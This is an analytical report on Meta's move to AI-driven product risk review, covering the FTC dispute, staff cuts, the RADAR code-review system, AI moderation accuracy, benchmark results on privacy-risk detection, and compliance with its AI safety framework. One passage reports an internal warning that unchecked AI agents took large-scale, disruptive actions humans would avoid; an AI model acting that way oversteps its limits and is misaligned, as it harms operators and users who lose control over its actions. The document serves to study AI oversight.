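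In January 2025, the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) rejected Meta's objections to the agency's authority. That May, an appeals court held that Kelly could hear Meta's challenge after all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Meta again asked the court to stop the FTC. The government opposed the request in April 2026, arguing that Meta had settled under a law that lets the agency modify its orders, MLex reported in *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

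At the latest known hearing, around mid-November 2026, Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. No ruling on that argument is publicly known. The proposed halt to launches has never taken effect, and Meta remains bound by the 2020 order.

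## How AI-driven risk review works

Meta reduced its privacy reviewers' power over launches shortly before it began to automate much of their work. In February 2025, The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* described an internal post that gave product teams the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Previously, unresolved disputes could go up to Zuckerberg. Executives thought the reviews had slowed launches. Social Media Today pointed out that Meta had publicised its $8 billion of privacy spending only a month before the change.

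In March, Protti wrote on Workplace, Meta's internal communications tool, that the company was "empowering product teams" as it changed how it managed risk. A current employee told NPR's Allyn and Bond that automation then expanded through April and May. Their 31 May report is the most detailed outside account of the new process.

Within a few months, Meta automated reviews and moved the power to stop a launch from privacy staff to product teams. As a result, people outside the product team would examine fewer projects and have less power over those they did examine. Meta could have made either change alone, by automating reviews but letting privacy staff keep that power, or by letting product teams decide after hearing from human reviewers.

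### One project from questionnaire to launch

Suppose an Instagram team wants to let users save the places they have visited and share the list with friends. Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve this feature before the team could launch it.

Under the new system, which Meta outlined on an internal slide, the product team completes a questionnaire about its project. In most cases it then receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies areas of risk and lists the requirements the team must meet. For example, the team might have to delete a user's list within a set time if the user asks, a type of rule Meta cites on its privacy page. Engineers build the feature, the product team verifies that it meets the requirements, and the feature launches. Nobody outside the team has to look at the project before launch unless it goes to manual review.

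Accounts differ on what the instant decision settles. EMARKETER described it as a decision on whether a project could go ahead. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed that kind of description in a LinkedIn post in June 2025. According to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*, he wrote that the tool flagged the legal and policy requirements for a product, that it played no part in decisions about risk, and that its main purpose was to save experts time.

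The slide partly supports Sherman, since the system produces a list of conditions and not just a yes or no. But if no person reviews the project, choosing those conditions is the main decision about its risk. For example, an abusive former partner could use a shared list of places to track someone. If the system missed that danger, the team could meet every requirement and still launch an unsafe feature.

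The outcome also depends on what the team writes in the questionnaire. People in a hurry to launch may leave out an awkward detail or never think of it. The same omission could mislead a human reviewer, but a group of specialists from several departments is more likely to notice it.

The last step before launch has become more rigorous for some requirements. Katriel Cohn-Gordon, a Meta engineer, explained the change in a conference talk in June 2026. He criticised reviews in which teams answer questions and submit screenshots to prove that they have done what the reviewers asked. *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs* (Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov, 2026) proposes setting the requirements in advance and checking them automatically, much as engineers already test new code. For a deletion requirement, an engineer would write a script that checks whether users' data can be deleted. Meta had about 500 requirements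 by then, and roughly half relied on automated checks.

A script of this kind is better evidence than a manager's word or a screenshot, because it tests the system itself and can run again whenever someone changes the code. People presumably still have to confirm the other half of the requirements. Some of these may be hard to automate, since a program can check whether a database deletes a record more easily than whether a notice makes sense to a 14-year-old.

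Some of Meta's automation, including these scripts, is not AI in the usual sense. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) explains that conventional compliance software follows rules written by people, while newer tools use a trained model to judge whether a product complies. A script gives predictable answers but can only check what its author anticipated. A language model can interpret a description of a product that nobody anticipated, but it may invent a fact or misread a rule. Meta's public descriptions often mention AI and automation together, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the process depends on each.

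### Who asks for a human review

Under the process described on the slide, people review a project if it involves new risks or if the product team wants more feedback. This manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

New risks may therefore miss expert review, because someone has to recognise that a risk is new before an expert can examine it, and the people best able to recognise it may never see the project. The Instagram team might regard its list of places as a small extension of existing location features. A specialist in domestic abuse would probably disagree, but would learn about the feature only if the team or the software flagged it.

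Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. He said the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy or give them an incentive to prioritize it. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger had also seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He supported some automation to make reviews more efficient, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta automated too much.

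Meta's privacy page contradicts part of this, describing privacy as a core component of performance evaluation for engineering teams. Both accounts could be accurate, because a manager can count launches every quarter, while a privacy failure may come to light years later, after the responsible engineers have moved on. Krieger left Meta before the new process began, so his evidence is about the company's incentives and earlier self-assessments, not how well the current software works.

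In October 2025, The Week, summarising a New York Times report, described a somewhat firmer rule, under which AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them afterwards, while people would continue to review products with high or novel risks. The May slide mentioned new risks but not high ones. Meta may have tightened the rule since then, or the two reports may describe the same rule in different words. Either way, the level of human review depends heavily on who classifies a project as low-risk, which Meta has not explained publicly.

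### The 90% figure

According to the internal documents, Meta planned to soon automate "up to 90%" of its risk assessments. There is no public data on what share it has automated since. The change would also give product teams more say over risk, and Protti told staff it was meant to simplify decision-making.

At Meta's more recent rate of 1,800 reviews a month, automating 90% would leave about 180 for people, or eight to nine each working day. This could free experts to examine difficult projects much more closely, if those projects reach them.

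The percentage of reviews that Meta automates does not measure how much risk it has handed to software. Most changes to a large app are probably minor, so Meta could automate nine reviews in ten and still have people review every serious change. However, Allyn and Bond reported that the automated system would approve most changes of certain important kinds, including critical updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people may share content. Some of these are hard to call low-risk, since a change to a recommendation algorithm can alter what hundreds of millions of people see.

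The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in three sensitive areas: AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity. Automating some of these reviews need not be reckless, because even sensitive areas include trivial changes, such as moving a button in the settings for teenagers' accounts. The risk depends on which reviews Meta would automate within each area, and it has not published those limits.

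Later evidence suggests that automation did spread beyond privacy. In June 2025, the introduction to *Meta's risk evolution* (Fennessy and Sherman, 2025), a public conversation between a privacy professionals' association and Sherman, described a company-wide process that covered more kinds of risk and used more automation. The job cuts that October mostly affected people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to insiders cited by The New York Times. It is less clear how far Meta automated reviews of youth risk or AI safety. In these documents, "AI safety" is an area of product review, separate from the approval of models.

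### Meta's replies and the critics

Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a statement reproduced in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, that Meta was improving its processes to identify risks better as its privacy programme matured.

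Automation could make risk reviews more consistent, because software can apply the same requirement every time, while two human reviewers may treat the same change differently. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade and now runs the consulting firm Anchor Change, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could also reduce duplicated work. She argued that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. But she also said that such systems need human checks.

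Several current and former employees, speaking anonymously, were more worried. A former executive said that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, would create higher risks because Meta would be less likely to prevent harm. A current employee close to the review process called the change "fairly irresponsible", since reviewers provided a human perspective on how things could go wrong. Another former employee thought it might be self-defeating, because every new Meta product attracts intense outside scrutiny that regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously, and a quick internal review could simply delay dealing with them.

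These people knew the company well, but they were making predictions during the roll-out, and none of them pointed to a harmful feature that the new system had approved. Current reviewers also had jobs to protect, although Krieger and the former executive had already left. Their strongest point is that a human reviewer can argue that Meta shouldn't build a feature at all. The process on the slide gives teams a list of requirements for building a feature more safely, but it has no obvious place for that argument unless the team asks for a manual review.

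The audits Meta has promised would address some of these concerns. If auditors find that the software keeps missing a certain risk, staff can correct it for later projects. How well this works depends on how many decisions the auditors check and how soon. If they audited 5% of 1,620 automated reviews a month, they would check 81, and a rare but serious mistake could easily be among the other 1,539. An audit after launch also comes too late for users the feature has already harmed.

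The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected to AI-driven risk review altogether. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that a major purpose of risk assessment is to identify new or unintended risks, which AI cannot do because it copies patterns in its training data. If Meta trains a system on its past approvals, they write, the system will learn to accept whatever the company used to accept. They also argue that a reviewer has to consider who will use a product, how they might misuse it and whom it could affect, as well as understand its code and data. Their example is Facebook's decision to let advertisers choose which racial groups would see housing advertisements.

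A current language model can suggest ways to misuse a product that no earlier review mentioned, so the claim that AI can't find new risks is too strong. Such a model could well have spotted the problem with housing advertisements if asked to look for discrimination. The argument about past approvals is more persuasive. Meta has not disclosed how it trained its review system, but by 2024 it was using earlier reviews of similar projects to automate parts of the process. If those reviews were too lenient, the software could repeat their mistakes more consistently than people would.

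EPIC's own evidence also shows that human approval doesn't guarantee safety. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. They were approving a policy for chatbot behaviour, not necessarily reviewing a product, but they had the right expertise. EPIC sees the underlying problem as Meta's leaders putting engagement before safety, which neither software nor a larger review team would fix. It wants regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them for outsiders to examine.

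### The European Union

Meta planned to treat the European Union differently. According to an internal announcement seen by Allyn and Bond, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would remain responsible for decisions about products and user data in the EU and for overseeing them. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires large companies to police their services more strictly and protect users from harmful content.

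EMARKETER took this to mean that the changes would not apply to risk assessment in the EU. Allyn and Bond wrote more cautiously that European users might be "somewhat insulated", which fits the announcement better. The announcement assigned decisions to the Irish office, but its reported wording does not rule out using the same questionnaire or AI system there. The main protection for Europeans may be that a separate office, answering to European regulators, can object to a launch. Users elsewhere could also benefit if Meta fixes a feature worldwide after an objection from Ireland, but Meta could instead launch the original version outside the EU.

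### The job cuts of October 2025

In a memo to employees on 22 October 2025, obtained by Business Insider, Protti said Meta was eliminating jobs in its risk organisation. He wrote that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process, and that this had made its compliance work more accurate and reliable. He said some areas needed fewer people because technology could now handle many routine decisions, leaving staff to concentrate on the most complex ones. Meta spokesman Thomas Richards confirmed the cuts and the memo, according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*.

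The cuts affected product risk programme managers and two other teams, Shared Services and GSP, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. CPO Magazine gives GSP's full name as Global Security & Privacy and reports that Meta merged it with other compliance staff, including the data protection officer's team. The loss of programme managers fits the new process, because an automated review doesn't need anyone to lead specialists to an agreement.

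Many reports put the number of jobs at more than 100. The earliest identifiable source for this figure is not the memo but The New York Times, which cited people inside Meta. According to CPO Magazine's summary, they said that at least 100 employees were losing their jobs or moving to other ones, so the total may include transfers. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* used the figure in its headline and credited Business Insider with breaking the story, which could suggest that the number came from there too. However, Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, relied on Business Insider and called the number "unspecified".

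Meta has not confirmed the figure. In November it declined to tell Bloomberg Government how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance. Meta had earlier counted more than 3,000 employees who focused mainly on privacy, and a hundred people would be about 3% of them. But many of those employees did not review products, so the share of reviewers who left could have been much higher. These cuts were separate from the roughly 600 jobs Meta eliminated in Meta Superintelligence Labs the same week.

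Accounts of the motive vary. The Week mentioned reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down product development. Dina El-Kassaby Luce, a Meta spokeswoman, told Bloomberg Government that the restructuring reflected the programme's maturity and would help the company innovate faster. Radical Compliance noted that the published parts of Protti's memo mentioned automation but not AI, and suggested that Meta might have improved its procedures enough to need fewer people. That is a fair reading of the memo alone, but NPR had described AI-driven decisions five months earlier, so the automation Protti meant very probably included AI.

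Meta's defence of the new process relied on experts reviewing difficult projects and auditing the automated decisions. Meta may have kept enough specialists for both tasks if the cuts mainly removed people who had handled routine cases, as the memo implies, but these safeguards would be weaker if it also lost experienced reviewers. The published accounts give job titles and a rough total for the people who left, but not their seniority or expertise.

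The 2020 order does not forbid Meta from using automated compliance tools, but regulators have said little about how far a company under such an order may rely on them. Stacey Brandenburg, a privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the company using an automated tool, rather than the vendor, would probably remain responsible for the tool's mistakes. Meta built much of its own system, so there may be no vendor to hold responsible.

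### Risk Review in 2026

By March 2026 Meta was openly describing the automated process. Protti wrote that the company was turning privacy review into Risk Review, a wider programme "with AI at its core" that covers privacy, safety and security. Experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin. The AI system now completes much of the paperwork and finds the relevant requirements. It also scans product proposals for possible problems and gaps in the code, and suggests solutions before the product reaches testing.

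This system does more than the one on the 2025 slide. If it works as Protti describes, it can find some problems that a team left out of its questionnaire, and it keeps monitoring protections after launch. It can also check a product against many policies and laws from around the world, which change too often for any one reviewer to know them all. But if AI misdescribes a feature when it fills in a form, a busy product manager may accept the description, and the rest of the review will then be based on a false account of the product.

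Protti said that in most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy, oversee it continuously and focus on new or high-impact problems. People also write the rules that govern the system. He described the goal as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

"Double-check" could mean that an expert examines every automated review or only a sample. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and it had recently cut its risk staff because it needed fewer people for routine decisions. Checking every review would bring back much of the manual work Meta wanted to remove, so a sample is more likely. Sampling would also match the audits Meta described in 2025. If experts check only a sample, many features still launch without any specialist looking at them.

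Two versions of Meta's privacy progress update also show how its description of the process has changed.

| Subject | Version covering 2024 | Later version, which mentions events in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the process | Privacy review | Risk review, which includes privacy review |
| Average volume | 1,400 products, features and data practices a month | 1,800 a month |
| Main method | Privacy experts from different departments assess each project | Product teams apply hundreds of reusable requirements built into the review system |
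| Disagreements | Teams escalate them to product and policy leaders, and ultimately to the chief executive | The risk review section has no passage on escalation |
| Staff | More than 3,000 people focus mainly on privacy | The opening gives no headcount |

The average volume of reviews rose by 29%. Meta may have launched more features or reviewed a larger share of them, and AI may have made this possible. But the later total covers all risk reviews, so it may include some that the earlier total left out. The increase is not evidence that the reviews became better or worse.

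Meta may have kept the escalation step even though the later version doesn't mention it. That version describes the whole process differently, and the rule may remain in internal documents. Teams may also have fewer disagreements to escalate when software applies a standard requirement and no panel of experts debates the project. But the internal post of February 2025 had given product teams the final say on privacy risks, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to take disputes up to Zuckerberg. Fewer disputes probably reach him now, but the evidence doesn't establish what happens when a privacy expert and a product team disagree.

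When existing requirements do not cover a new AI product, Meta still refers the critical decisions to senior experts instead of automating them. The first chatbot with a new ability should therefore get more human attention than later ones with the same ability.

Turning those decisions into requirements lets Meta apply an expert's judgement to many later products, but later reviews can also repeat any mistake in the original decision. A requirement that suits one product may be wrong for another. For example, experts might approve a chatbot's long-term memory for adults, and a different team might later offer the same feature to teenagers. The system would need to recognise that the change of users creates a new risk, or the product team would have to ask for a human review.

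## What is known about how well automated review performs

Meta does not appear to have published an error rate for its automated risk review, or any results from the audits it says it performs on automated decisions. In March 2026 Protti wrote that AI helped teams address concerns "faster and more accurately", but he gave no figures. Meta's privacy progress update mentions internal audits, a team that tries to bypass the company's privacy controls, and continuous checks on technical safeguards, but does not report what any of them found.

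The public versions of the independent privacy assessor's reports do not fill this gap. The redactions in the 2021 assessment cover a passage apparently about AI and other automated technologies, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. The public copy of Meta's 2024 response to the FTC omits much of its discussion of the 2023 assessment. Both assessments predate the 2025 changes, and the current assessment period probably runs until April 2027.

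In August 2026 Meta settled with 51 states and territories over teenagers' online safety, agreeing to a decade of commitments on Facebook and Instagram. Independent auditors will check whether Meta keeps these commitments, and their findings will be reported publicly, according to Protiviti's *Beyond Meta* (2026). Protiviti was Meta's first privacy assessor and sells auditing services. The audits may or may not examine how Meta reviews new features.

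For now, the closest evidence comes from other work that Meta has handed to AI, and from an academic test of language models.

### RADAR and low-risk code changes

The best figures are for RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves some changes to Meta's code without a human reviewer. Meta calls a proposed code change a "diff". RADAR assesses whether a change is likely to break something, but not whether a feature is a good idea or how it could affect users' privacy.

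*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) says that Meta automated the review of low-risk code changes because AI coding tools were producing more code than people could check. In a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, the average change by a human developer roughly doubled in length, and the share of changes that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours fell.

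A change goes through several stages:

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote it. If an AI tool wrote it from a preset prompt, RADAR checks that prompt's record over the past 60 days. A single incident disqualifies the prompt, as does a high rate of reversals or rejections by people.
2. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law.
3. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes go further. For AI-written changes the limit is usually the safest 20%, or 50% if the prompt has a good record.
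4. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security flaw sends the change to a person.
5. Changes that pass join the codebase. AI-written ones wait for a set time first, during which a person can still reject them.

Changes skip the language model if a tool made them by applying a fixed transformation that people have already vetted. When a human author's change passes, the author can add it immediately and have a colleague review it later. A stricter test decides whether the change needs that later review at all. Each part of the company can set its own risk limits. One has effectively switched off the risk score for AI-written changes and relies on the language model.

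By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, of which 331,720 (about 62%) had been merged into the codebase. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes. RADAR-reviewed changes also caused production incidents (failures in live services) at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

These comparisons are weak evidence of whether RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR handles only changes that Meta has already sorted as low-risk. Deleting unused code, for example, rarely causes an outage no matter who reviews it. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 10,000 changes caused incidents, the flagged group would contain 1,000 changes and 60 incidents, a rate of 6%. The other 9,000 changes would contain 40 incidents, a rate of about 0.4%.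 The unflagged rate would be about one-fourteenth of the flagged rate even if the same people reviewed both groups with the same care. RADAR usually accepts a narrower range of changes than this unflagged group and adds other filters, so sorting alone could explain a much larger gap.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that their figures are not causal estimates. Their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap but cannot separate the effect of the review from the effect of the sorting. They also had experts examine every incident, and the experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That addresses the right question, but the paper does not give the number of incidents or explain how the experts decided. Meta could get a better answer by sending a random half of the eligible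 changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

The evidence on loosening the risk limit is weaker still. Meta raised the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without making the code less safe. But they do not report the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. They also give incident and reversal rates only for all 535,000 changes combined, not separately for before and after the limit was raised. Other parts of the system may also have changed during that period.

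The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

RADAR is still good evidence that Meta can automate a large volume of routine technical checks, with strict entry rules and few known failures. That evidence applies only partly to product risk review. Faulty code tends to show up when a service fails or an engineer reverses the change. But a feature that lets an abusive former partner track someone may work as its engineers intended, and neither of RADAR's safety measures would register the harm. Meta has also explained which code RADAR may not approve, but it has published no comparable list for risk review.

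### Incidents across the company

Meta's company-wide figures are less encouraging than RADAR's. Katie Paul of Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (August 2026) on Project OT, a plan to give AI agents much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off about 10% of its staff in May but later stopped planning a second round for November. By then, internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the expected productivity gains.

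According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40% in a year, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. An internal post in April warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta declined to comment on these figures.

The additional incidents don't contradict RADAR's results, because they may have come from riskier changes that RADAR never handled or from agents acting directly on Meta's systems. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, so incidents may have become rarer per change. But a lower rate doesn't help users much if the number of changes grows faster than the rate falls. The same could happen in product review if automation lets Meta launch many more features.

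In June, hackers used Meta's new AI customer support bot to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant one belonging to the Obama White House. Meta requires a risk review before launch, so the bot presumably had one. It is not publicly known whether software or people conducted the review, or whether anyone had foreseen this kind of attack. Human reviewers can miss security flaws too, so this one failure does not show whether automated or human review works better.

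### AI in content moderation

Meta has published more about accuracy in content moderation, where reviewers decide whether posts and advertisements break its rules. Citing Axios, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of this work by June 2026. Meta aimed to pass 90% by the end of the year for certain kinds of content, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. This target is separate from the 90% target for risk assessments in the 2025 documents.

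*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, March 2026) reports that in early tests, the company's newer moderation systems caught twice as much content soliciting adults for sex as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to deploy such systems widely only after they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

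In November, Meta told the Guardian that its latest tests showed AI making 13% fewer mistakes than humans and finding 10% more violations, on average. This was a smaller advantage than Meta had claimed in March, but the two figures are compatible because the March figure covered only one kind of content and the November figure was an average. In its statement, Meta did not say how large the tests were, what the underlying error rates were or who decided which answers were correct.

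*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a much worse account that employees gave the Guardian. They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up. Some teams had lost a third or half of their staff. One employee called the situation "really a mess", and another said it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could correct a mistake in a complicated case.

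Both accounts could be accurate. A system can do better on average but worse in particular languages, and an average over millions of simple cases would hide that. Staff also hear disproportionately about failures, and their complaints are partly about losing colleagues who used to fix errors. Cutting those jobs could leave mistakes uncorrected for longer even if AI makes fewer of them. The employees gave no error rates, so their accounts are better evidence of where the system fails than of how often it fails.

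Meta regularly publishes one measure, an estimate of the share of all Facebook and Instagram posts that it wrongly removed. In late 2025, it put this share at less than 0.1% for a quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the rate stayed consistent in the following quarter, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. The rate compares mistakes with all posts, most of which nobody would consider removing, so it is less reassuring than it looks. With 200 billion posts, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million wrongful removals. The share of removals that were wrong would be more informative.

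Moderation is also easier to automate than risk review. A moderator applies a written rule to an existing post, and Meta has huge numbers of past decisions to learn from. Users can appeal removals, which reveals some errors. A risk reviewer has to predict what people will do with a feature nobody has used yet, and users can't appeal a review they never hear about. Good results in moderation are therefore weak evidence that automated risk review works. The failures that staff describe are more relevant, because spotting an unusual danger in a new feature depends even more on context than moderation does.

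### How well language models find privacy risks

*PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) is an academic test that comes closer to the task itself. The researchers collected 499 privacy impact assessments that experts had written for US federal agencies. In 73 of them, the description of the computer system was separate enough from the privacy analysis for a fair test. The researchers gave language models only the description and asked for up to ten privacy risks and ten remedies. Another model compared the answers with the 451 risks and 831 remedies the experts had documented.

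The models found fewer than half of the risks. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 found the most, at 47%, but only 35% of the risks it listed matched the experts' analysis. GPT-5.4 mini found 42% and had the best balance between finding risks and avoiding unmatched ones. The models missed 30.5% of risks involving security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91.2% of those involving people's ability to see, correct or challenge information about them.

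Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet suitable for automating formal assessments. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, because all five models they tested were small and four dated from 2024 or early 2025. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better. A risk that the experts had not listed could also be real. Meta's system can draw on hundreds of company requirements, which is the kind of specialised structure Zheng and colleagues recommend. Their results by subject may be more useful to Meta, since they suggest that a system could reliably handle familiar security problems but still overlook risks to people's rights.

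### A worked example of missed risks and audits

Meta has not published the figures needed to work out how many dangerous features escape human review, but a hypothetical calculation can show the scale. If Meta has reached its planned 90% automation, software decides 1,620 of its 1,800 reviews a month and people decide the other 180. Suppose 5% of all projects, or 90 a month, are high-risk, and the software misses 40% of these, or 36. That miss rate comes from the example for Meta's code-risk score, which caught 60% of harmful changes while flagging 10% of all changes.

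People would then review 54 of the high-risk projects, and the other 36 (432 over a year) would launch without anyone outside the product team examining them.

Suppose auditors later check a random sample of *n* of the *N* automated decisions. Each missed project has a 1 − *n*/*N* chance of being left out of the sample. If there are *K* missed projects, the chance that the auditors find none is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*. The table uses the exact calculation and assumes that auditors recognise every high-risk project they check.

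| Share of high-risk projects that the software misses | High-risk projects launched without human review each month | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 128 (8% of automated reviews) |
| 20% | 18 | 248 (15%) |
| 10% | 9 | 458 (28%) |

Auditors need to check more reviews as the software improves, because rarer mistakes are harder to find. They also need to check more if they overlook some mistakes. If they recognised only half of the 36 missed projects, they would need to check about 250 reviews instead of 128.

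Auditors can find one mistake much more easily than they can measure how many there are. In the 40% case, missed projects make up 2.2% of the automated reviews. To estimate that share to within one percentage point, auditors would need to check about 550 reviews a month, a third of the total. If they combined a year's results, they could check far fewer each month, but a serious fault might then go unnoticed for months.

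Even a well-designed random audit with 128 checks would find only about three of the 36 dangerous features on average. The other 33 would stay live unless those three led auditors to a common cause. Meta could find more by checking more of the projects that only just qualified for automation, but it would still need a random sample of the rest to find projects that the software had wrongly rated as very safe.

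## What the changes mean for adherence to the framework

Meta itself holds most of the evidence on whether it follows its safety framework. When Meta introduced the second version in April 2026, it wrote that its preparedness reports "will show how we are meeting" the framework's standards. To judge that for a particular model, an outsider would need to establish five things:

1. Testers finished the required tests before the release decision, and tested the released model or a more dangerous version of it.
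2. Someone compared the results with the thresholds and assigned a risk level, both before and after safeguards.
3. A person with the power to refuse saw those results and approved the release.
4. Meta published the record soon enough for outsiders to act on it.
5. Somebody who does not answer to the model's builders examined the underlying evidence.

Meta could provide everything except the independent check by publishing an honest and complete report. Without that check, readers cannot tell whether testers left out an unfavorable result, or whether managers set the launch date before anyone signed the ratings.

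The closest thing Meta describes is an internal governance team that periodically reviews risk management and oversees product teams' compliance. The team is part of what Meta calls a "Lines of Defense" model. Usually, in such a model, the staff who run a process manage its risks, a compliance group oversees them, and internal auditors check both. Meta does not say who fills these roles for Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and has not published findings from the team's reviews.

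### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 two months after publishing the *Frontier AI Framework*, so it is the natural first case for examining adherence to the framework, though very little about it can be confirmed.

| What an outsider would need to see | What is public for Llama 4 | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tests | A model card that mentions red teaming and names the main risk areas, without a detailed account of the weapons or cyber tests | Partly |
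| An assigned risk level | No published rating | No |
| A decision by someone able to refuse | A rule that a "leadership team" approves releases, without names | No |
| A published record | The model card, but no research paper at release | Yes, though thin |
| An independent check | No known outside review of compliance | No |

The framework may not have applied to Llama 4, because Meta (2025) limited it to models that at least matched the most advanced ones. At launch, Meta compared Llama 4 Maverick favourably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Google had released the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro less than two weeks earlier. Meta could have decided that neither Llama 4 model had reached the frontier and that the procedure was unnecessary. If Meta applied the procedure, the release implies that it rated the models' risk as moderate, at least after safeguards.

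The framework's transparency section did not require Meta to publish a report on each model. Meta wrote only that it planned to continue sharing relevant information through "artefacts like model cards and research papers", and set no deadline or required contents. Releasing Llama 4 without a paper broke with Meta's practice but did not clearly breach its framework. A year later, Meta committed to publishing a preparedness report for each frontier release.

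There is no public sign that Meta released Llama 4 before its testers had finished, or that managers overrode a high risk rating. But Meta could have published the same Llama 4 model card even if it had skipped the whole procedure. It disclosed much more about Muse Spark, including risk ratings, many test scores and the titles of the two responsible officers. Outside groups tested parts of that model, but no independent party is known to have checked whether Meta followed its procedure.

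### Whether the breakup of the Responsible AI team weakened adherence

Breaking up the Responsible AI team in November 2023 probably did not make Meta follow its framework less faithfully. Meta published the first version 15 months later, so it had no such rules to stop following at the time. Neither version gives the team a role. The team had no known veto over releases, and it worked mainly on fairness, privacy and transparency, not on weapons or hacking.

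Meta's published testing for those dangers improved with Llama 3.1, after the team was gone, and didn't become less extensive again until Llama 4 in 2025.

The best reply is that the framework has no role for a central team because Meta no longer had one when it wrote the rules. Neither version guarantees that anyone outside the research and product teams will review residual risk. If the Responsible AI team had survived, Meta might have given it that job permanently, and its director could have objected to a launch without being responsible for delivering the product. On this view, the breakup did not cause Meta to break any rule, but it helped make the rules easier to satisfy.

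That is plausible, but it assumes the team would have gained an authority it had failed to gain in more than five years. Meta could also have created a new independent reviewer in 2025 or 2026. In the 2026 framework, it instead gave final approval to the executive who runs model development, which affects adherence far more directly than the team's breakup does.

### Whether automated product review weakens adherence

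Automated product review is more closely connected to the framework. In the 2026 version, Meta lists a "mandatory risk review process for new launches across the company" among its accountability measures. Meta says this process demonstrates that risks are sufficiently mitigated and verifies before launch that the safeguards are in place. This is presumably the same Risk Review that Meta has rebuilt around AI. According to documents NPR obtained, Meta also considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, in 2025.

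The two processes could overlap when a product team gives an approved model a new function. Meta commits to a new preparedness report if a change, such as adding a tool for running code or analysing biological data, materially increases the model's abilities in a dangerous area. After smaller changes, the model keeps its existing rating, and Meta presumes that the existing safeguards are enough. The framework does not specifically assign anyone to decide which changes are material.

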